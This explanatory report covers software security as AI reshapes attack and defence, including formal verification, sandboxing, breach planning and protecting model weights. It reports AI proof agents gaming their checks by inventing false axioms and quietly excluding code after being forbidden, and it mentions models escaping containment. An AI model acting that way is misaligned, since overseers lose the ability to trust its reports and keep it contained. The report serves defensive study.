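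The guarantee also has conditions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them openly:

- About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm are correct, and so are the 1,200 lines that start the kernel.
- The hardware works as its documentation describes.
- Devices that can write to memory directly, such as some network cards, don't overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, attackers can't learn anything from how long operations take.

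The developers know that the last condition is false on real hardware, and in 2026 they were still working on a proof of protection against timing leaks. Some properties do not hold on every processor, so a buyer has to check which proofs apply to the version in use.

An attacker who finds an unknown flaw in a driver or an application can take over that program on seL4, as on any other system. The proof means the attacker can't break the kernel's separation to reach the rest of the system, as long as the proof's assumptions hold and the designer gave the program few permissions.

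### Flaws that escaped a proof

Most failures of verified software have come from code or assumptions that the proof did not check. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher describes using a Claude agent to look for bugs in lean-zip, a compression program whose main functions AI agents had proved correct in the language Lean. After 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the program's own code. But it found a crash in the unverified part that reads archive headers, and a serious overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on.

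The overflow occurred when the runtime added 24 to n to calculate how much memory it needed to store n bytes. If a file gave a length close to the largest number the computer could represent, the sum wrapped around to about 23. The runtime then set aside only that many bytes and read far more data into them. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger the overflow. Lean's release notes for April 2026 record the fix.

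Cryptographic libraries have had similar problems. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two libraries known for their verified code. Nine were in parts without proofs, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs themselves, where a mistake is harder to notice because the checker reports success.

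A wrong specification can also pass every check. In one project in *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote and verified an implementation of SSH, the protocol that OpenSSH uses. An agent swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. The proofs still passed because they covered only errors such as overflows. Testing against a real OpenSSH server, which other people had written, exposed the mistake. The opening exchange worked, but the first encrypted packet failed.

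The checker can have flaws too. Version 4.32.1 of Lean fixed a bug that let a malicious program get a false statement accepted as proved, according to Lean's July release notes (2026). Two months later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, which made a tiny fake proof of that famously difficult theorem appear valid. Such bugs are a reason to run important proofs through a second, independent checker, but they don't suggest that ordinary proofs are often wrong.

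These failures are still much narrower than those of unverified software. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw in lean-zip had to search the runtime and the header reader instead of the compression code. This is an improvement, but it helps users little if the unverified code is easy to break.

### AI and the cost of proofs

Writing proofs suits AI systems because the checker rejects a wrong proof however convincing it looks. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs of 4,257 theorems from the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. Claude Opus 4.7 proved all of them again in about 380 hours, with up to 30 retries for each. It had no internet access, and its proofs differed from the published ones except in trivial cases. People had already found the right theorems to prove,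 which is a large part of the work.

The cost of verifying small, important programs has fallen sharply. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI took 11.4 hours and $467 in model fees to verify a library that Signal uses. The library's developers had reported a five-month effort by three people, which would be about $260,000 in labour at the $210,000 a year that RAND assumed for an exploit developer. The AI started with a specification of what the library should do and a set of trusted mathematical facts, so the two figures don't cover the same work, but even a tenth of the human cost would be over fifty times the model fees.

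Philipp's one direct comparison gives a smaller saving. A junior developer needed six weeks to write one encryption scheme and prove it free of run-time errors, while an AI agent needed about six hours of human supervision to do the same. The agent therefore reduced the human time by a factor of about 40, or 20 if review and preparation are included.

Proofs for larger programs still cost a lot. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that AI proofs of seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals would cost $0.9–1.8 million, based on one earlier agent's average of $12.60 per problem. The 20 person-years of human effort would cost $4.2 million at RAND's rate. Newer models may cost much less per goal, or may fail to prove the hardest ones.

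By autumn the projects were much larger. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem, published in October, in which Claude wrote security proofs for 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of nearly 1.5 million per library. No person could review that much, so users depend on the proof checker and on the much shorter statements of what Claude proved.

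In November, Google DeepMind's agents verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to individual machine instructions, with over three million lines of proof (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*). The security firm Zellic had already announced a proof covering a whole Linux program in machine code, which avoids having to assume that the compiler is correct (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). These proofs don't protect a Signal user whose phone an attacker has taken over, because the phone displays the decrypted messages.

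AI agents also cheat when a check is weak. An early version of Sun and colleagues' system reported that it had completed 97.1 percent of the proofs. An audit found that 11 of them rested on axioms the agent had invented, all but one of them false, and that another 5 had caused proofs elsewhere to fail. The instructions had forbidden both. The only rule that held throughout was a ban on changing the specification, which software enforced. Philipp's agent made the prover assume facts it couldn't prove. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began excluding code from the proof instead.

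Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells this service, but the SSH mistake supports their claim. We can state exactly that decompressing a compressed file must return the original, but nobody has a comparable statement for a browser or an office network. A small edit to a program can also invalidate many proofs, which Tweag (2026) considers one of the method's biggest burdens. AI should reduce that burden too, provided the developers rerun the proofs after every change.

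### Isolation and the software that enforces it

Isolation leaves a component's flaws in place but limits what an attacker can do with them. A sandbox restricts risky code, such as the browser process that displays web pages. Privilege separation divides a program into parts and gives each part only the permissions it needs. If an OpenSSL server had kept its private key in a separate process that could sign messages but never reveal the key, Heartbleed could have leaked passwords from the main process but not the key. An attacker who took over the main process could still have requested signatures, but only until the owner noticed and shut the attacker out.

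Old programs can benefit from this without being rewritten. According to the seL4 Summit programme, a satellite project runs existing flight software on top of seL4 in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. Developers can then move applications one at a time out of the virtual machine and into the more secure system. Until they do, a flaw in the old software can still disrupt everything else in the virtual machine.

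The isolating layer is usually software too, and Wasmtime shows how it can fail. Wasmtime runs programs in a format called WebAssembly, and cloud companies use it to run untrusted code from customers. Each program can use only its own memory and the functions its host provides. Wasmtime's developers write it in Rust and fuzz it continuously, and researchers had proved that parts of its main compiler, Cranelift, were correct.

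In spring 2026 the Wasmtime team searched its code with AI tools for three weeks and found 11 vulnerabilities, two of them critical escapes from the sandbox (Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories*, 2026). One was in the supposedly verified translation rules of Wasmtime's compiler, Cranelift. The developers had changed the rules in version 32 without updating the mathematical model behind the proof. After they updated the model, the verification tool found the same bug. Rust's checks didn't prevent the bug because they don't cover the machine code that Cranelift produces, which is where the mistake was.

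The spring search found nothing new after its second week. But in October the maintainers disclosed two more escapes, both in Cranelift, and rated each 9.9 out of 10. One affects all types of processor and the other only 64-bit Arm. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that the Arm flaw was still present in the versions released in April to fix the earlier problems, so the spring search had missed at least one critical flaw.

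An attacker can use either October flaw only by getting a vulnerable copy of Wasmtime to compile a program the attacker controls. This is a serious obstacle when a company runs only its own code, but cloud services routinely compile strangers' programs, and one escape might expose other customers' data. The maintainers had reported no attacks by late October. A service that needs more protection can add another layer, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer, but it will run more slowly and use more memory.

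#### Removing features and connections

Isolation works better when less code is exposed. Administrators who had built OpenSSL without the heartbeat feature were immune to Heartbleed, even in the two years before it was discovered. They lost almost nothing, since few websites needed heartbeats. NSO could attack iPhones through a 1990s image format because Apple's message-handling code accepted it, although hardly anyone sends such images. Removing a feature removes every flaw in it, known or unknown. But most features have some users, and owners often don't know which features their systems depend on.

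A one-way network link, or data diode, lets data travel in only one direction because one end of an optical cable has only a transmitter and the other has only a receiver. A power plant can use one to send measurements to its head office. An attacker who controls the office computers can't send anything back through the link, whatever flaws the plant's software has. An archive of secret files can use the reverse arrangement to receive files without being able to leak them through the link, though a malicious file could still damage the archive.

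With a one-way hardware link, the receiver can't confirm what arrived or ask for it again, and the plant still needs another way to get software updates. If engineers bring those in on removable drives, malware can get in the same way Stuxnet did. Enforcing one-way flow in software is harder, and researchers working on seL4 are still trying to ensure that a supposedly one-way channel doesn't leak information backwards through timing.

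### Rowhammer

Even perfect software depends on hardware that can fail. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in closely packed rows. In an effect called Rowhammer, a program that reads the same rows hundreds of thousands of times in a fraction of a second can drain charge from neighbouring rows and change bits there, including bits that belong to another program.

In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues produced memory errors in 110 of the 129 modules they tested. The following year, Google researchers used such errors to gain full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary program, by changing the tables that determine which memory each program may use. The attack required no software bug, so neither Rust nor a proof about the kernel would have stopped it. The seL4 developers say their proof doesn't apply if the hardware is faulty.

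Manufacturers have added protections, such as refreshing memory rows next to heavily used ones, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them. The attacker usually has to run code on the same machine, so putting valuable secrets on a separate computer is a better defence than a stronger sandbox on a shared one.

### Detection and recovery

The remaining measures assume that an attacker has already got in. They don't depend on knowing which flaw the attacker used, so they can work against a zero-day as well as an old vulnerability.

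Network segmentation divides a network into groups of machines and allows only the connections between groups that people need. In a company with 1,000 computers on one open network, an intruder on one computer can try to attack the other 999. If the company splits them into 20 groups of 50, the intruder can directly reach only the other 49 in the group, plus whatever the permitted connections expose. Someone has to maintain the list of permitted connections, and exceptions tend to accumulate. Attackers can also break in through the firewalls that enforce the boundaries, and they often exploit flaws in such devices.

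Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen password or key is useful. If a thief steals a login token at a random point in its lifetime, it will work for another 30 minutes on average if it lasts an hour, and another six months if it lasts a year. If Microsoft had retired its 2016 signing key on schedule, the key would have been useless to Storm-0558 in 2023, however the group got it. Short lifetimes do little against an intruder who still has access to the system and can steal each new token.

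Logging can help defenders notice what an attacker does after breaking in. The State Department detected Storm-0558 through an alert, although nobody there knew about the stolen key. Segmentation makes detection more likely by forcing the attacker to take more steps. If each step has a 10 percent chance of setting off an alert that somebody acts on, the chance of detection is 41 percent after 5 steps and 88 percent after 20. These figures hold only if the alerts are independent, but a skilled attacker who knows what the defenders watch for can avoid many of them at once. Logs should go to a separate machine, since an intruder with full control of a computer can delete the records on it.

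The damage these measures prevent is hard to estimate because organisations that adopt one usually differ from others in many ways, but individual attacks give some idea. In 2017 the program NotPetya wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk, including nearly all the servers that controlled who could log in. Maersk had backups of many systems but not of those servers. It recovered because a power cut had disconnected one of them, in Ghana, before the attack, leaving its data intact. The company rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and still put its losses at $250–300 million. A restoration test on spare machines would probably have revealed the missing backup. At least one copy also has to be out of an intruder's reach, as the Ghana server was by luck. Backups can't undo a theft, such as the theft of the State Department's emails.

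A manual fallback can keep an essential service running while people rebuild its computers. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours, although the control systems took much longer to repair. This worked because the switches didn't depend on the computers and the crews knew how to work them by hand. At Natanz, the system meant to protect the centrifuges ran on controllers that Stuxnet could reprogram, so the attackers disabled it.

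## Whether a security plan may assume that AI cannot break a given system

Backups, separate logs and hand-operated switches cost money, and an organisation could save much of it if it knew that no attacker would get in. "AI cannot break this system" is too vague to justify that saving. A chatbot with ten minutes and no network access might fail to break a system that a spy agency could break by running thousands of AI agents for a year.

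A usable version names the system, the attacker, the access and budget the attacker starts with, and a period. For example: "Until December 2029, an attacker with $10,000, the best publicly available model and an ordinary patient's login will not obtain other patients' records from this server." Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, put their question in the same form, asking what it would take to protect a given asset against a given class of attacker. Their five classes come from RAND (2024), a report on protecting AI model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Each class has a matching security level, meant to stop it:

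| Class and level | The attacker is roughly equivalent to | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skill | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a state's support | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

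AI changes what these budgets can buy. Developing a working exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine with Mythos Preview cost about $1,400, so a class 2 attacker with access to such a model could afford seven such exploits. A plan that claims to stop class 2 attackers therefore has to specify the year to which the claim applies.

### Attackers that improve while the system stays the same

A security plan that relies on attackers not having today's best AI model holds for about half a year, because open-weight models are about six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Many industrial controllers and medical devices stay in use for ten years or more. Attackers may not have to wait even half a year, since Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports a demonstration that a good harness puts frontier-level cyber skills within reach.

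A small yearly risk also grows quickly if attackers keep improving. A 1 percent chance of a break-in each year adds up to 7 percent over seven years. If the yearly chance starts at 1 percent and doubles each year, the total is 28 percent after five years and 82 percent after seven.

Sistany describes this problem in the Common Criteria, an international certification standard. An evaluator can certify a product with known, unfixed flaws if exploiting them would take a more capable attacker than the certificate covers. Evaluators judge this partly by the time and expertise an attack needs, and AI reduces both. But certificates come up for review when the product changes or the certificate expires, not when attacks start to require less time or expertise. Sistany recommends recording the price assumed for an hour of an attacker's work, so that someone can check whether it is still accurate.

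### What a clean scan proves

Many organisations will want to rely on an AI scan to justify assuming that AI cannot break a system. Suppose a program is expected to have about 20 flaws, based on its size and history, and a scan catches each one independently with 95 percent probability. The maker fixes everything the scan finds, and a repeat scan comes back clean because it misses the same flaws. The expected number of flaws left is 20 × 0.05 = 1. If the original number follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20, the chance that at least one flaw remains is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 percent. To bring that below 1 percent, the scan could miss only about one flaw in 2,000.

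A first scan should find about 19 flaws. If it finds none, either the program is much better than expected or the scan didn't work. The maker can test the scan by planting a few known flaws and running it again.

The 63 percent also depends on the misses being independent. If the scan finds all 20 flaws 19 times out of 20 and finds none the other time, the expected number left is still 1, but there is only a 5 percent chance that any remain, in which case all 20 do.

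A catch rate of 95 percent is generous. Based on the figures in WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), Claude Opus probably caught less than 8 percent of the Firefox flaws that either it or Mythos Preview found.

A remaining flaw does harm only if an attacker finds it. If one flaw is expected to remain and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker has about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one. If a better model raises the chance for any given flaw to 50 percent, the chance of finding at least one rises to 39 percent. A scan that finds no flaws therefore gives the most assurance against attackers who use the same tools as the software's maker.

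Flaws that the scan cannot reach further weaken the assumption that AI cannot break the system. They may be in a supplier's component, the device's built-in software or the network's configuration. If there are five of these on average, the total number of remaining flaws averages six, and an attacker with a 50 percent chance of finding each flaw has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Improving the scan's catch rate from 95 to 99 percent would lower that chance only to 93 percent.

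### When both sides have the same tools

Software makers and attackers can often use the same models, and it isn't obvious who gains more. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, modelled the search for flaws with a simple formula:

discoveries per month = c / tᵃ

Here t is the number of months of searching so far, c sets how fast the search starts, and a sets how quickly it slows down. They took a to be about 3 for simple fuzzing and 0.4 for a large group of people working separately, based on earlier research.

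The result depends on whether a is above or below 1. With c = 100 and a = 3, a search finds 49.5 flaws between month 1 and month 10, and would find only 0.5 more if it continued forever. A maker who runs this tool for ten months before release leaves almost no flaws for an attacker with the same tool to find. With a = 0.4 and the same c, the maker finds 497 flaws in that time, and an attacker who continues to month 100 finds almost 2,000 more.

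Making the second tool ten times as fast doesn't help the maker catch up. After ten months, the slow version finds 40 flaws a month and the fast one still finds 158. Lohn and Jackson therefore conclude that faster tools help defenders, but that more creative ones, which keep finding new flaws for longer, may do more harm than good.

The best AI models seem to be closer to the creative kind. In the Windows test described earlier, the strongest model was still finding many new bugs after Grok had almost stopped. The test was too short to fit a curve, and any fixed release has a finite number of flaws. Lohn and Jackson's advice to avoid developing creative tools is of little use now that attackers can get them, because a maker without such a tool would know less about its own product than the attackers do.

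They also modelled what happens after discovery. In their data, about half of vulnerabilities had an exploit within 50 days, and after 100 days only half of machines had patches for half of the vulnerabilities. If AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, 30 percent more systems would be exposed at day 100 than before, because people would still be slow to install the patches. Eliminating the time needed to write patches, with exploits no faster than before, would cut exposure at day 100 by about 20 percent. Installing patches five times as fast would cut it far more. (The paper gives a decrease of "400 percent", which is impossible and presumably means that exposure falls to about a fifth.)

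Whether attackers get a chance to use a newly discoverable flaw depends on this sum:

days exposed = days to write the fix + days to install it − defender's head start − days to build the exploit

Suppose a fix takes 17 days, as Heartbleed's did, installing it takes 43 days, the recent median, and developing an exploit takes one day. Users are then exposed for 59 days. A maker who gets a new model six months before attackers do can have the flaw fixed and the update installed months before they get the model. The maker has no such head start against a state with an equally good model. A device that never receives updates stays exposed regardless of who finds the flaw first.

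Other models give attackers a more general advantage. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* concludes that the advantage is structural and that a defender's best response is to build stronger boundaries between systems. The paper acknowledges that its model's variables can't be measured, so the model doesn't establish that attackers have the advantage, though it can explain why they might.

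### The case for planning on a break-in

Confident claims about security have often been wrong. Experts had thought the kind of attack used in FORCEDENTRY's second stage was a solved problem on phones, and part of Wasmtime's compiler had a proof that no longer matched the code. RAND lists organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered serious breaches, including US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. The list is one-sided, because defences that work don't make the news. But many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

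The two possible mistakes also have unequal costs. Imagine that a hospital can spend $2 million on separating its networks, testing its backups and rehearsing work on paper. A break-in would cost it $30 million without these preparations and $10 million with them. Preparing pays if

chance of a break-in × $20 million > $2 million,

that is, if the chance is above 10 percent. The hospital doesn't have to settle whether the true figure is 30 percent or 80. If it prepares and nobody attacks, it loses $2 million. If it doesn't prepare and someone breaks in, it loses an extra $20 million.

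Governments increasingly recommend that organisations plan for their systems to be breached. *Frontier AI*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations to "assume that they will be compromised", because AI helps attackers find new flaws and leaves less time to patch known ones. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* combines this rule, called assume breach, with zero trust. Under zero trust, users and machines must prove their identity for each request, even from inside the network, and get only the permissions they need. The advisory also recommends detecting and responding to stolen credentials within minutes, because an AI attacker can move through a network faster than people can follow.

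#### How RAND's levels use the same rule

RAND's security levels apply this rule in steps. Levels 1 and 2 consist mostly of good standard practice, such as prompt updates and strong logins. From level 3 upwards, the defender has to assume that attackers have something unexpected, such as a zero-day or an insider's help. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd's remark that, with a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and finding a particular bug in it is a detail.

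Level 3 requires two independent layers of security, level 4 requires four, and level 5 requires eight. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25 percent at level 3, 6 percent at level 4 and 0.4 percent at level 5. If better AI raises the chance per layer to 80 percent, the chance of getting through all of them rises to 64, 41 and 17 percent. Extra layers still help, but a model that is good at many kinds of attack weakens them all at once.

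At level 4, the defender relies on specialised hardware instead of software at the most critical points. At level 5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The levels come from interviews with 32 experts, not from tests. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought level 3 would already stop everyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

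### The case against assuming it everywhere

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that such warnings cannot be proved wrong. "Someone will break this system" gives no date, so it remains possible however many years pass without a successful attack. "A system without measure X is insecure" cannot be refuted either, because that would take a secure system without X, and nobody can observe that a system will never fail. A single successful attack, however, refutes the opposite claim, that X is enough. New evidence can therefore show that defenders need more measures, but never that they can drop one.

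Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, uses passwords to show that treating every protective rule as necessary can lead to impossible demands. Users are told to choose a different strong, random password for every account and not to write any down. Each rule protects against some attack, but a user with 100 accounts and 40-bit random passwords would have to memorise 4,525 bits, with 4,000 for the passwords and 525 for which one belongs to which account. That is like learning the first 1,362 digits of π.

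Herley criticises the phrase "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" because its meaning can stretch to fit any result. The claim that "a sufficiently capable AI could break this" is open to the same objection, so a vendor could use it to sell any product.

The objection doesn't make the system safe, though, and Herley doesn't argue that untested measures are worthless. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. A hospital could give testers a current model, $10,000 and a receptionist's login, and let them attack two copies of its network, one with segmentation and one without. If they reach the patient records equally often in both, the segmentation isn't helping against that attacker. Herley notes that some attacks are so rare that measuring a defence's effect would mean observing millions of users for years. Staged attacks avoid this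 problem, and an AI attempt on a simulated network costs between $800 and $4,000, so even a medium-sized organisation can afford several.

Some security measures aren't worth buying even if a break-in is certain. In the hospital's calculation, one such further measure would cost $2 million and save $1 million.

#### Which flaws attackers use

Attackers also ignore most flaws. By Chauvin's count, CISA's list of exploited flaws gained one entry in 2025 for every 200 flaws published. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre puts the share exploited at about one in 100, with only around one in 1,000 a zero-day when first exploited, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

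Such lists are incomplete. Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine* reports signs of exploitation for more than 17,700 CVEs, roughly ten times as many as CISA lists. The company maintains EPSS, a free score that estimates how likely attackers are to use a published flaw in the next 30 days, and sells more detailed versions. The company accepts that flaws are dense and concludes that defenders should rank them by their probability of exploitation. Two flaws can both be rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity while one has a 97 percent chance of exploitation and the other 0.1 percent.

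This is a good argument against treating every flaw as an emergency, but a weaker argument that a particular system is safe, because an attacker needs only one way in and EPSS can't score unpublished flaws.

An organisation with a limited budget also has to choose between repairing flaws faster and containing break-ins. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems, with AI finding flaws eight times as fast as before. Faghani claims in the abstract that segmentation can limit the spread of an attack better than faster repair in networks with a few heavily connected hubs. But in the paper's results for such a network, doubling repair capacity worked better than segmentation. The score, which is higher when more of the important systems are compromised, was 0.83 with segmentation, 0.66 with doubled repair capacity and 0.62 with both. Because the inputs are invented, these results don't settle which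 works better in a real network, but they give no reason to neglect patching.

### Assumptions a plan can rely on

A security plan can rely on a few small parts of a system rather than trusting all of it or none of it. The claim about each part should cover one property, list its conditions and have a review date. For example, a plan might claim that the seL4 kernel will stop a compromised driver from changing the payment program's memory if the hardware works as documented, or that nobody can send data into the plant through a particular one-way link.

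Such claims avoid Herley's problem because they state that something is sufficient, so a single successful attack would refute them. Herley makes the same point about proofs, which start from assumptions about what an attacker can't do. If one of those assumptions is wrong, an attack can expose it.

The conditions need as much protection as the part. Sistany warns that a team under pressure to release may weaken a specification until the proof passes, and that the change looks like ordinary engineering. Sistany therefore wants teams to review changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code. For a physically separated part, the usual weak point is whatever people carry across the gap, as at Natanz.

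### A plan for a store of model weights

Suppose an AI company's researchers internally use its newest model, whose weights fill 2 terabytes. The company wants to protect the weights from a class 4 attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service, for three years, and it could not undo a theft.

| Decision | If AI can't break the servers | If it can |
|---|---|---|
| Install updates quickly, require strong logins, keep few copies | Yes | Yes |
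| Vet staff, guard the building, require two people for sensitive actions | Yes | Yes |
| Where the weights are | A company cluster behind a firewall | A separate network with no outside connection |
| Limit on outgoing data | A software setting | Hardware that the servers can't reprogram |
| Where the access logs are | On the same cluster | On separate, protected hardware |
| Response to a suspicious login | Investigate while work continues | Disconnect the cluster first |

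The first two rows are the same under both assumptions. Updates and strong logins protect against low-effort attacks that need no new flaw, and NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* recommends them along with removing unused software and accounts. Vetting and guards matter because even perfect software would not stop bribery, extortion or armed break-in, which are among the 38 ways to steal model weights that RAND found.

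The other rows depend on whether the company trusts the software on its servers. OpenAI's July incident is a reason not to trust it, since OpenAI's models escaped through the one program allowed to fetch packages from outside.

The limit on outgoing data is the best candidate for a protection the company can rely on. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's level 5, includes a physical limit meant to prevent theft of the weights even if other measures fail. If the hardware lets out 10 kilobytes a second, sending 2 terabytes takes 6.3 years, whatever software the attacker uses. An attacker who can compress the weights to a quarter of their size needs only 1.6 years, so for a three-year plan the company should lower the limit to 5 kilobytes a second. It must also make sure that the weights can't leave by any other route, such as on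 a drive that someone carries out.

This works only for internal use. A public service that sends out a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs a limit of at least 4 megabytes a second. At that rate the whole file could leave in six days, or a day and a half if compressed. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to normal work. On these figures, both groups could be right, the first about internal use and the second about public services. If the company wants to sell access to the model, it has to plan for possible theft or accept a much weaker guarantee.

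Small secrets need other protection too. A new training method might fit on one page, which would take about a second to send at the slower limit. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, an employee can also give such a method away in conversation.

The most expensive decision is whether to prepare for a class 5 attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that level 5 security is beyond what private companies can provide alone. Each extra layer costs much more than the last, and much of the benefit goes to society, so the company has too little reason to pay for it. Government money or shared facilities could change that.

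The company could now order the parts that take years, such as shielded buildings and security features in AI chips, and postpone the restrictions that would slow its researchers most. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on these slow parts so that a laboratory could reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. The company's plan should name the events that would end the postponement, such as a test in which an AI agent with a researcher's login gets any part of the weights past the hardware limit.
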